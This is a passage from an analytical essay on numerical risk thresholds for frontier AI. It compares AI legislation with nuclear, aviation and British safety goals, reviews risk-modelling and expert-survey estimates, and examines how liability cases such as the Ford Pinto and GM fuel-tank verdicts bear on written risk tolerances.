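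| California, New York and Illinois laws | "Foreseeable and material" | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | The developer, through its framework |
| Great American AI Act draft | "Foreseeable and material" | The same figures, without the single-incident condition | The developer, through its framework |
| Anthropic's draft bill, as reported | "Foreseeable, imminent" | The same figures | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

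The American laws and bills in the table specify how severe a harm must be, but describe its probability only with an adjective. The EU Code and the Seoul commitments give no figure for either severity or probability. The state laws require developers to define capability thresholds, which a company can do without anyone, inside or outside it, choosing an acceptable chance of disaster. The EU Code comes closer to forcing that choice, since a signatory has to justify to a regulator why it considers a risk "acceptable".

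An earlier version of New York's bill came closer to stating a probability. It required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. If "probable" means more likely than not, this limit would have been very loose, because a model with a 40% chance of killing hundreds of people would have fallen within it. A court might instead have read the phrase as a test of causation, which would have set no limit on probability. The amended law uses "foreseeable and material" instead.

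The other is a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy before release. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the department would run tests to assess the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", including loss of control and threats to critical infrastructure. The government, rather than the company, would then estimate the risk. But if the department found a 2% chance that a model would escape its developer's control, somebody would still have to decide whether that was acceptable.

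## How nuclear and aviation regulators arrived at their numbers

American nuclear regulators put off setting an acceptable level of risk for about thirty years. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for "adequate protection" of the public and left it to decide what was adequate. Two years later, the commission told Congress that safety depended partly on reducing the probability of accidents to "an acceptable minimum". The phrase gave no number, and it could appear in an AI developer's safety framework today.

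The commission did have a technical excuse, because nobody could yet calculate how likely a reactor accident was. Engineers instead imagined a severe accident, made pessimistic assumptions about it and checked that several layers of protection would hold. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, says officials in those years did not directly address the question "how safe is safe enough?" or quantify the risk they were accepting.

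Some experts were more willing to propose limits. In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority suggested one based on both the frequency of accidents and the amount of radioactive iodine they released. In 1973 the American commission's own staff suggested that accidents exposing people to more radiation than the siting rules allowed for should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. The staff had no established way to check whether any American reactor met that limit.

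The Reactor Safety Study of October 1975 introduced a method for estimating how often accidents would damage a reactor. Analysts start from a fault such as a burst pipe, follow it through the safety systems that should respond, and multiply the probabilities of each step. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100 (both figures are invented), that sequence damages the reactor about once in 100,000 years. Adding up the frequencies of all the sequences gives an estimate for the whole plant, though it covers only the accidents that the analysts thought of.

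The NRC, which Congress had created in 1974, still had no safety goal when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. Within two months, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended that it consider numerical safety goals. A presidential commission and the NRC's own special inquiry both urged the agency to explain more clearly how much safety it was aiming for, and the NRC agreed.

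The NRC took another seven years to settle on its goals. The advisory committee published trial goals in 1980, and industry groups countered with their own. In 1981 the NRC held two workshops for companies, public interest groups and academics. It published a draft policy in 1982, revised it in 1983 for a two-year trial and adopted the final version in August 1986.

The early proposals show how much the method still left to judgement. The advisory committee estimated that pollution from a coal plant would kill 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated. On that basis, it proposed that a nuclear plant should cause at most 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output, and preferably fewer than two. General Atomics, a reactor company, offered two alternative limits, 100 or 0.1 eventual cancer deaths, for accidents with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Failure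 data could not have settled which limit to use, because the thousandfold difference between them concerned how much safer nuclear power ought to be than other sources of risk.

### A tenth of one percent

The 1986 policy has two goals in words. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and their risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity. To give "significant" a meaning, the NRC compared the risk from a plant with the risks its neighbours already faced, and set the ratio at 0.1%:

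- **Prompt death in a reactor accident:** an average American's yearly chance of dying in an accident was about 5 in 10,000, and 0.1% of that is 5 in 10 million.
- **Death from cancer:** the average yearly chance was about 2 in 1,000, and 0.1% of that is 2 in a million.

Industry guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2020 converts the objectives into the absolute figures. The objectives themselves are percentages, so the permitted nuclear risk rises if Americans start dying in accidents more often. Comparisons between AI models also have a shifting baseline, but theirs shifts faster.

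The prompt-death objective covers an average person living within a mile of the plant, and the cancer objective covers people within ten miles. If 2,000 people live within a mile, the first objective allows at most one expected prompt death among them per thousand years. The NRC chose 0.1% without calculating it, reasoning that the ratio was low enough for people living or working nearby to have no special concern about the plant. It added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant.

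Neither objective limits the size of a disaster. The NRC had worded the cancer objective as a limit for the population, but the advisory committee pointed out in 1985 that it really limited individual risk, because it did not depend on how many people an accident affected. With 10,000 people inside the ten-mile circle, the objective allows one expected cancer death in fifty years, and with a million people, it allows two every year. The committee's 1980 proposal had included limits on total deaths and given extra weight to accidents that killed many people at once. The final policy has no numerical limits or weights of this kind. It also has no number for land contamination, although the NRC's staff raised that issue in 1997, in 2000 and after the Fukushima accident of 2011.

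### Goals without legal force

These figures are not legal limits. *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001), a memorandum from the NRC's most senior official to its commissioners, notes that the 1986 policy "was not a regulation", though it influenced regulatory decisions. During the trial period, the NRC ruled out using the goals to license plants and barred parties from litigating them in its hearings. In 1990 the commissioners decided that risk estimates were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards.

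The NRC uses the goals mainly to judge its own regulations. If plants that comply with the regulations pose more risk, as a group, than the goals allow, the regulations need tightening. The goals also help the NRC decide when to demand improvements to existing plants beyond what adequate protection requires. These improvements must bring a "substantial" gain in safety that justifies their cost, and the NRC treats a reduction of at least 1 in 10,000 in the yearly probability of reactor damage as clearly substantial.

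Damage to the reactor stands in for deaths because engineers can estimate it from the plant alone. Estimating deaths also requires assumptions about wind, evacuation and where people live. The NRC therefore uses two frequencies as substitutes. Severe damage to the reactor core should occur less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large release of radioactivity before the neighbours have had time to evacuate less than once in 100,000. Working backwards, these fit the objective for prompt deaths:

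- 1 in 10,000 (core damage) × 1 in 10 (the containment fails early) = 1 in 100,000
- 1 in 100,000 × 1 in 20 (an average neighbour dies) = 5 in 10 million

The 1 in 20 follows from the other figures. The staff chose the 1 in 100,000 by using existing plant studies to work out what frequency would keep the risk of prompt death within the objective.

In 1986 the commissioners had proposed an earlier substitute, that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million years of operation, but they hadn't said how large. The staff spent years on a definition and concluded in 1993 that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, so the commissioners let them stop. California's "more than 50 people" has the opposite gap, since it gives a severity but no probability.

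The NRC's newest rules give applicants more freedom. Part 53, an optional licensing route for advanced reactors that the agency completed in March 2026, requires an applicant to propose an overall measure of risk and a target for it. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* reports that a proposal on health objectives was among the parts of the draft that changed. One member of the public asked for an "actual number set" of acceptable risk, and another wanted the 1986 objectives written into the rule. The NRC declined both, replying that the objectives were one acceptable approach and that applicants could propose others (NRC, 2026). In August it issued a draft guide to acceptable approaches, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026).

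The NRC's process is more like the EU's Code of Practice for AI than the usual contrast between the two industries suggests, since in both the company proposes the standard and an official examines it. But unlike an AI company, a reactor company must propose a target for risk, starts with a published example of a target the NRC will accept, and cannot operate until the NRC has agreed.

### One in a billion

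Aviation regulators started from crashes that had already happened. The record showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of these. If new designs were to do no worse, their systems could cause at most one serious accident per 10 million hours. The regulators then assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each be catastrophic, and divided the allowance equally among them:

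> 1 in 1,000,000 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The famous figure is therefore a limit on one kind of failure, though it is easily mistaken for the risk of the whole aircraft. Campos and colleagues convert the allowance for one failure condition to one catastrophe in 114,155 years of flight by a single plane. The allowance for all 100 conditions together is one in about 1,142 years. The regulators began with an accident rate from all causes equivalent to one in 114 years.

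The count of 100 catastrophic failure conditions is a convenient assumption, and the total risk depends on it. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have three times the intended risk. Still, the derivation gives each engineering team a limit on its share of the total risk, which the nuclear goals do not. The binding American rule requires only that such failures be "extremely improbable", and the numerical limit appears in the guidance on how to comply. American law on AI also relies on an adjective, "material", but has no comparable guidance.

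### Britain's two limits

The British limits that HSE applies to the public, 1 in 10,000 a year at the top and 1 in a million at the bottom, originated in the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Suffolk. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in 1987 that HSE publish guidelines on the nuclear risks that people should have to tolerate. HSE did so in 1988 and later extended the scheme to other industries.

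HSE first set the upper limit for workers at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year, because that was about the most that people in dangerous jobs ordinarily accepted. It set the upper limit for the public ten times lower, because people who live near an industrial site have the risk imposed on them for the benefit of society at large. For the lower limit, HSE chose 1 in a million per year, which it judged a very small addition to the ordinary risk of dying, about 1 in 100 per year averaged over a lifetime.

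The American objective for prompt deaths, 5 in 10 million, is half Britain's lower limit and 200 times stricter than its upper one. Britain refuses risks above its upper limit and still applies ALARP below it, whereas the American figure is a target, so the gap doesn't show that Britain tolerates reactors 200 times as dangerous. Anyone who borrows a number from another industry needs to know whether it is a limit or a target.

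### Whether the same conditions hold for AI

All these numbers came from authorities that could refuse permission. The NRC licenses reactors, the FAA certifies aircraft, and HSE's inspectors licensed British nuclear sites. For frontier AI, the EU's AI Office reviews developers' own justifications. No American agency licenses models, although the US government suspended Anthropic's models in June 2026, which showed that a government can stop them. Authority alone may not be enough, since the Atomic Energy Commission could license reactors from 1954 and never set a safety goal.

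Regulators could also define the limits of what they were regulating. A reactor stays in one place, so the NRC could consider the risk to people within a mile and count years of operation. A general-purpose model has no equivalent surrounding area, and if the developer publishes its weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone run a copy, nobody can count the copies. A model that customers can reach only through the developer's servers is easier to define limits for, because the developer can count its uses and switch it off. Even then, the model may be obsolete within a year, whereas the NRC had several decades of experience with broadly similar water-cooled reactors. The NRC still accepted that its substitute measures might need to differ for other designs.

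The lack of failure data is probably the largest gap. Pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to count the failures, but AI has no comparable record for the steps that lead from a chatbot's answer to an epidemic. But in the nuclear case, experts proposed limits in 1967 and 1973, before the Reactor Safety Study gave American regulators a way to estimate whether reactors met them. Choosing a limit did not have to wait for the ability to measure, although official adoption did. The advisory committee also knew in 1980 that independent estimates of the same risk would differ significantly, and it proposed numbers anyway as a yardstick for engineering judgement.

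The NRC left sabotage and the theft of nuclear material out of the 1983 version of its policy because it saw no basis for measuring those risks. It promised to do everything necessary to keep them very low, but didn't give a number. The risk that terrorists use an AI model to obtain a biological weapon is much more like sabotage than like a burst pipe. The nuclear goals therefore offer no precedent for setting a number for deliberate misuse, which takes up a large part of AI developers' frameworks.

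Regulators also need a baseline to compare a number with. The NRC used everyday accidents and cancer, HSE used dangerous jobs, and aviation used its own past accident rate. Biological attacks and cyberattacks happened before frontier AI, so a regulator could decide how much AI may add to their risk, though attacks that kill thousands are too rare to give a firm baseline. Loss of control over an AI system has no earlier rate. The comparison of nuclear power with coal also has no good equivalent for frontier AI. A country that gives up a reactor can get the same electricity elsewhere and count the deaths that causes, but it is much harder to say what would replace a frontier model and how many people the replacement would harm.

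In the United States, the Three Mile Island accident forced regulators to consider how much risk was acceptable, as dramatic accidents often do. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations, Behrens and Özcan observe that several dangerous industries got risk limits surprisingly late, after harm to the public had drawn attention. They cite American dams, which had no federal safety procedures until 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed. AI has had warnings, including the Hugging Face breach that preceded OpenAI's decision to rewrite its framework, but a company revising its own rules falls far short of a presidential commission. The British case suggests that an accident isn't strictly necessary, since Layfield's inquiry concerned a proposed reactor. If the law required developers to apply before building an unusually powerful model, an application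 could raise the same question.

### Who chose the numbers

Behrens and Özcan compared nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. They found that in all four, government agencies commonly define how much risk is acceptable, companies have to show that they meet the standard, and inspectors check repeatedly. AI companies, by contrast, mainly governed themselves. This difference mostly remains, because the American state laws passed since then let developers set their own thresholds.

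The four industries agree less about numbers. Food regulators set maximum pesticide residues. Medicines regulators in Denmark and Japan weigh each drug's benefits against its harms. Australia's aviation authority relies on individual safety cases more than its American and European counterparts do. France sets its limit for reactor failure at 1 in 100,000 a year, ten times stricter than the American figure. In all four industries, somebody other than the company decides how much risk is acceptable, and every company of the same type in a country faces the same rules. This evidence is only suggestive, because Behrens and Özcan deliberately picked industries with well-developed risk management.

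They also make the American nuclear system sound stricter than it is by saying that operators must demonstrate core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year and large releases below 1 in a million. According to the NRC history, the core damage figure is a benchmark, and the large release figure is a guideline that the staff gave up trying to define. This example is risky for people who want firm limits for AI, because an opponent who looks it up will find that the regulator declined to make the goal binding.

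In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) of the AI Now Institute argue that governments have failed to agree on acceptable risks from AI, and that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have filled the gap with weaker standards of their own. They say these groups justify the weaker standards by pointing to an arms race with China and to speculative existential risks, even though the US set its nuclear standards during a real arms race. They also accuse the field of taking over terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" while dropping the demanding procedures the terms used to describe. Their main concern is military use, where they fear that unreliable models will endanger both soldiers and civilians.

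They rely mainly on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later pioneered risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy, technologists should only measure the risk, and elected or appointed decision-makers should weigh it against public values. He saw experts making that judgment themselves as a sign of autocracy. By this standard, an AI company can estimate its model's risk but should not decide whether that risk is acceptable.

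Technologists and companies did propose numbers for acceptable nuclear risk, which complicates this account. In 1981 Starr, then at the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, proposed an acceptable upper bound of a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per person per year. Khlaaf and West cite this as an example of a threshold from the nuclear era, but it is 200 times looser than the objective for prompt deaths that the NRC adopted. Starr also wanted to rely heavily on the industry's financial interest in protecting its plants, an argument AI companies would welcome. The public was protected because industry proposals were made openly, alongside rival ones, to a commission that could choose a stricter limit.

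Developers have published no number comparable to the nuclear ones, so it is also hard to show that AI thresholds are numerically weaker. The criticism is most convincing where an existing limit already applies. If a manufacturer puts an AI model into an aircraft's flight controls, the limit of one in a billion per flight hour covers a catastrophic failure whether a valve or the model causes it. Khlaaf and West reject the suggestion that such a system need only match an average human, because AI fails differently and less predictably than people do. A manufacturer that couldn't show the model met the limit would have to keep it out of the controls or surround it with other systems that did.

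## The objection that AI risk cannot be estimated

Anthropic and Microsoft defend their lack of numerical limits by pointing to how little anyone yet knows about the risks. This argument is serious because, as Koessler and colleagues note, few past incidents are on record, so estimates must rest mostly on modelling and expert judgement, which are less reliable. Both methods work poorly for very rare disasters and for ones that nobody has thought of.

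Even a good record would soon go out of date, because attackers look for ways around a chatbot's filter and can tell others what worked. Engineers also can't build up an estimate from the reliability of a model's parts, because nobody designed the parts. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that training fits a vast number of internal values to data, which leaves even the developer without a blueprint of how the model works. People can then use the finished model for almost anything. Developers know what their models can do, but governments hold the intelligence on who might want to misuse them, so neither has all the information needed to estimate misuse.

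Competent people can therefore reach estimates that differ by orders of magnitude. Suppose a developer's limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, and one team puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 while another puts it at 1 in 100,000. Whether the model passes then depends on which team's estimate is used, and the developer has an incentive to prefer the lower one. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. On this view, a developer that promises specific tests and safeguards is more honest than one that claims to keep the risk below 1 in 10,000.

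### The case for setting a limit anyway

Koessler and colleagues call the lack of reliable estimates the main limitation of risk thresholds, but they still want developers to set them.

The argument for risk limits that depends least on good estimates is that they can be set before a model is finished. A company with a finished, expensive model has a strong incentive to decide that whatever risk it poses is acceptable. A limit set in advance makes that harder, although it also gives the company a reason to understate the risk. A limit also makes a decision depend on the estimate, so managers can't simply ignore a worrying figure.

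A common unit such as expected deaths would also let a company compare its precautions against different dangers. Without one, it might unknowingly set its capability threshold for hacking at a far higher level of risk than its threshold for persuasion. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that risk estimates would reveal this even without a limit on acceptable risk. A limit appeals to regulators because it leaves developers free to find better or cheaper safeguards, but the regulator must then check each company's estimate and may need to produce its own.

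Koessler and colleagues respond to the problem of open-ended uses with an analogy to tort and criminal law, where causing a harm doesn't always make someone responsible for it. A regulator could likewise limit the threshold to certain effects, such as large-scale harm from a single event when no other company further down the chain can be held accountable. They agree that choosing an acceptable level of risk involves hard moral judgements, including how to value a human life, but point out that companies already make those judgements implicitly whenever they release a model.

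One compromise is to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A developer would first choose a risk limit, say a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. It would then build a risk model, which traces the steps from an AI model's capabilities to the harm, and use it to find the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the developer can test for directly.

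Setting a capability threshold still requires a risk estimate, and any error in the risk model becomes an error in the threshold, where it is harder to see. But the developer can make the estimate before a finished model is waiting for release, so outsiders have time to criticise it.

For now, Koessler and colleagues would let risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them. A company that crossed one might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. It could keep a capability threshold that its own risk estimates suggested was too lax, if the capability brought substantial benefits or there was good reason to distrust the estimates. That is reasonable while estimates are poor, but a company that wants to go ahead could use either reason as an excuse.

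### Choosing a limit before measuring the risk

People can often decide how much risk they would accept, which is what a limit expresses, before they can estimate how large the risk is. A town can set a speed limit before its police own a radar gun, and nuclear experts proposed limits before they had an established way to check whether reactors met them.

Better measurement of risk wouldn't settle what level is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people, in which the acceptable yearly probability ranged from one in a million (Britain's limit for transporting dangerous substances) to one in 100 billion (Switzerland's limit for fixed installations and tunnels). A 100,000-fold difference is hard to explain by accident data alone, and at least part of it must reflect what the regulators were willing to accept.

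A limit also determines how precise an estimate needs to be. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 and the experts' estimates run from 1 in 50 to 1 in 1,000, the model fails whichever expert is right. If they run from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 1,000,000, it passes. Disagreement prevents a decision only when the estimates fall on both sides of the limit, and then the developer knows which disagreement to investigate.

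The two questions are partly linked, though. For a danger that already exists, such as cyberattacks, somebody has to estimate the present risk before deciding how much AI may add to it. People also accept more risk when they get more in return. Maritime regulators decided how much benefit should offset one expected death by borrowing a ratio from aviation, with company revenue as the measure of benefit. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, since revenue may not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific advances. A minister who expects AI to cure cancers will set a looser limit than one who expects it to improve advertising, and neither can yet show that the other is wrong. Each could still set conditional limits, one for a model with ordinary commercial uses and another for a model shown to save lives.

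Uncertainty about the risk can also change how much of it people will accept. Suppose the risk is probably 1 in 10,000, but there is a 10% chance that it is really 1 in 100. The average is then about eleven times the most likely figure:

> 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109, or about 1 in 900

A limit on the average would handle this case, but under deep uncertainty nobody trusts the 10% either, so there is no average to compare with the limit. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to such conditions. They describe an alternative from climate planning, Robust Decision Making, which tests each option against many possible futures. Its suitability for frontier AI is largely untested.

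These difficulties are most serious for a limit meant to balance risks finely against benefits, and less serious for an outer limit like HSE's upper one, which normally applies whatever the benefits. Choosing an outer limit still requires thinking about benefits, but a rough idea of them may be enough to rule out, say, a 1% yearly chance of causing a pandemic.

### What risk models can estimate so far

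Touzet and colleagues describe AI risk modelling as at an early stage. It should combine scenarios, which set out how a danger leads to harm, with estimates of how likely and severe that harm is. They found that most existing work treats the two separately, and that public estimates mostly go no further than measuring what a model can do.

The most detailed attempt to go further comes from SaferAI, the group behind the December 2025 ratings of safety frameworks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, using a method set out in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. With invented figures:

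> 100 groups × 10 attempts × 5% × $200,000 = $10 million a year

If AI increased the number of groups to 150 and their success rate to 8%, the expected damage would rise to $24 million.

Murray and colleagues broke down an attack's chance of success by step, much as reactor analysts follow a fault through the safety systems. They estimated each quantity for attackers with little or no AI, using threat intelligence and past cases. They then estimated how each would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular task from Cybench or BountyBench, two hacking benchmarks. When a more capable AI appears, an analyst can move to a harder task and read off a new estimate.

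The estimates rest on little human evidence. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts. Nine took part, and they estimated AI's effect for only one of the nine risk models, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. That model alone required about 50 estimates from each expert, each with a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. For the other models, the researchers had a language model play five different experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. A computer then drew repeatedly from all these ranges to produce a spread of possible damage.

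In seven of the nine models, the best AI of the time increased the estimated risk. But the human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance that a step would succeed. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the estimates are least reliable for the most capable AI, where a limit would matter most. The simulated experts predicted a lower total risk than the humans and were more certain of it, which is worrying in a tool that companies might use to assess themselves.

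Errors in the formula's four quantities also multiply, so if each were too low by a factor of three, the total would be 81 times too low. The benchmarks don't test social engineering, which is tricking people into giving attackers access. Murray and colleagues themselves advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

The models can help experts locate the source of a disagreement. Two experts whose estimates of total damage differ tenfold can find out whether they disagree about the number of attackers or the damage per attack, and then look for evidence on that point. Cyberattacks happen constantly, so experts can compare their estimates with real attacks. A model of how people might lose control of an AI system would have to rely much more on judgement.

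### A survey of 272 experts

The largest recent collection of such judgements covers 24 kinds of AI risk. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. The experts estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe by late 2030. Catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or an intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the global collapse of democracy.

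If organisations and governments added no further AI-specific safeguards, the experts put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, followed by 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective safeguards, both estimates fell to 12%. Five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 were at least 5%.

Saeri and colleagues describe these figures as summaries of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. The 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, from 16.9% to 26.4%, is for the panel's average estimate, so the true risk could easily lie outside it. The categories also overlap, which is one reason not to add the percentages together. For example, an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

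The definition of catastrophe is also broad. At HSE's 2001 value of about £1 million per death prevented, preventing a million deaths would be worth £1 trillion, many times the $100 billion in damage that also qualifies. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars, so a large AI-driven increase might qualify without killing anyone. Forecasters in earlier tournaments, which used a much stricter definition of around 800 million deaths, gave probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Because the definitions differ, the gap between those figures and the panel's is weak evidence of how far the two groups disagree.

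In a press release (GlobeNewswire, 2026), study co-author Neil Thompson said that nuclear power and aviation would treat risks at this level as intolerable. He is probably right, but the gap is smaller than it looks, because the experts were judging AI across the whole world over five years, while the nuclear and aviation figures apply to one reactor or one kind of aircraft failure. The world has a little over 400 power reactors. If each just met the American benchmark of one large early release of radioactivity per 100,000 years, the chance of at least one such release somewhere within five years would be about 2%. That is still well below 10%, and few such releases would kill a million people.

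### Personal probabilities of catastrophe

Some people in the field give their own probabilities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has put the chance of AI causing human extinction within three decades at 10% to 20%. Neither said what probability he would accept when giving these figures.

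Such numbers are poor evidence that anyone can estimate AI risk well. "Really, really badly" could mean many things, and Amodei's figure has no end date. His figure also covers the whole future of AI, so Anthropic can't use it to decide whether its next model is safe to release. Someone can have a hunch about the century and still deny, without contradiction, that anybody can calculate the risk from one product. Forecasters in one tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3%, several times lower than Hinton's figure for a much shorter period.

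But the hunches do weaken the claim that uncertainty alone keeps developers from stating a limit. Amodei was willing to estimate the probability of catastrophe on very little evidence, and his company would need less evidence to state an acceptable probability, because that is mainly a choice rather than a claim about the world. Stating a limit would have consequences that offering a hunch does not, because anyone who later estimated a risk above the limit could ask why the company had not stopped.

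## How liability law discourages a written number

Victims of an AI disaster could put that question to the company in court. Tort law, which lets people sue whoever wrongfully harmed them, already covers AI developers, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024). In the United States, a developer must take reasonable care not to injure anyone its work foreseeably puts at risk, including people who never used its model. In May 2024 there was little or no case law on general-purpose models, so a developer's lawyer had to reason from examples in other industries, and some from the car industry are discouraging.

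### From a written limit to a jury

Suppose a developer has promised to keep the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 or more people below 1 in 10,000. An attacker then uses the developer's model to kill 1,500 people, and the victims' families sue.

The families must first show that the developer's conduct led to the deaths. That may be hard if several companies helped build the system. The attacker's crime is also an obstacle, because courts now tend to excuse a company from liability for a third party's misuse of its product if the company could not have foreseen it. The written limit helps the families on this point, because a company would struggle to argue that an attack was unforeseeable after deciding how often it would tolerate one.

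If the judge lets the case proceed, the families can demand relevant internal documents during discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over evidence. They already have the published limit, so they look for emails about how the company set it. Perhaps the safety staff proposed 1 in 100,000, and managers chose the looser figure because the stricter one would have delayed a release. The families' lawyer can then tell the jury that the company knew people might die and picked the number that suited its schedule.

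The jury decides whether the company took reasonable care and, if it did not, how much compensation it owes. The jury may also award punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter and normally require something worse than carelessness, such as recklessness. Bexis, a writer on the Drug and Device Law blog, quotes the definition of recklessness in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law. Under that definition, a person is reckless if they know facts that create a "high degree of risk" and deliberately go ahead. A written tolerance is good evidence that the company went ahead deliberately. The company would argue that 1 in 10,000 is not a high risk, and the families would reply that it is high when the possible outcome is a massacre.

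Van der Merwe and colleagues note that most viable claims settle before a jury hears them. A damaging document would still affect the settlement, because both sides would bargain with a possible verdict in mind.

### The Pinto and its memorandum

In May 1972 a Ford Pinto, a small, cheap car, stalled on a California freeway. Another car hit it from behind, and the Pinto burst into flames. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns. The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge reduced the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the California Court of Appeal upheld the reduced sum in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981).

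Ford's own crash tests showed that the fuel tank could rupture at 21 miles per hour. Changes costing $15.30 per car would have made it safe at 34 to 38 miles per hour, about the speed of this collision or slightly higher. Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who ran the crash tests, testified that top management knew of the danger and went ahead to save money. At a meeting in April 1971, managers discussed a report on how much Ford would save by deferring even minimal fixes. The judges found evidence of a cost-benefit analysis "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits", and of "conscious disregard" for the probability of injury.

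Part of the judgment is more reassuring for a company that writes down its risks, because under the court's test, admitting that a disaster is possible is not enough for punitive damages. The trial judge had told jurors they could infer malice if Ford consciously disregarded the "possible results" of its conduct. Ford objected that this would condemn almost any design decision, because a safer alternative nearly always exists. The California Court of Appeal agreed that the test should refer to the probability of injury rather than its possibility, although it held that the judge's wording had made no difference in this case.

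Most people associate the case with a different document, the "Pinto memorandum", in which Ford compared the $137.5 million cost of a design change with $49.6 million in benefits, valuing each death by burning at $200,000. In the popular version of the story, Ford calculated that letting Pinto drivers burn was cheaper than changing the design.

The UCLA law professor Gary Schwartz corrected this in a 1991 article, "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case". According to a summary on the legal blog Overlawyered, he found that the memorandum was about American cars in general, not the Pinto or even Ford's products. The economist W. Kip Viscusi, citing Schwartz in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015), adds that it concerned fires after rollovers rather than rear-end collisions, and that Ford prepared it in anticipation of a federal safety rule. The memorandum's figures are consistent with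 the broader scope. The change would have cost $11 per vehicle, so $137.5 million would have paid for 12.5 million vehicles, far more than any company would sell of one small model.

The correction doesn't clear Ford, since the crash tests and the April 1971 report were about the danger that killed Gray. But it shows how a number can lose its context. Viscusi writes that lawyers used the rollover analysis in court as evidence of callousness. Nine years after Schwartz's article, MacCoun's *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* still described the analysis as a decision against an $11 alteration to each Pinto. An AI developer that gave a regulator a written risk tolerance might reasonably expect the same treatment.

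### General Motors and the value of a life

In 1973 an engineer named Edward Ivey made a similar calculation for General Motors (GM). He valued each death in a fuel-fed fire at $200,000, which came to about $2.20 for every new car. By that reasoning, GM should pay no more than that per car to prevent such fires. Ivey warned that a human death was "really beyond value, subjectively".

The memorandum resurfaced after a speeding drunk driver hit a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu from behind, severely burning six people. The plaintiffs said GM could have removed the danger by moving the fuel tank, for $8.59 per car. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $107.6 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages. One juror said afterwards that people seemed to be "just like numbers" to the company.

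Viscusi thinks GM's worst mistake was to set the value of preventing a death too low. Economists at the time of the trial put it at about $7 million, 35 times Ivey's figure. On that basis, preventing the fires was worth $77 per car, far more than the $8.59 the change would have cost. The jury could have used a sound cost-benefit analysis to condemn GM's decision.

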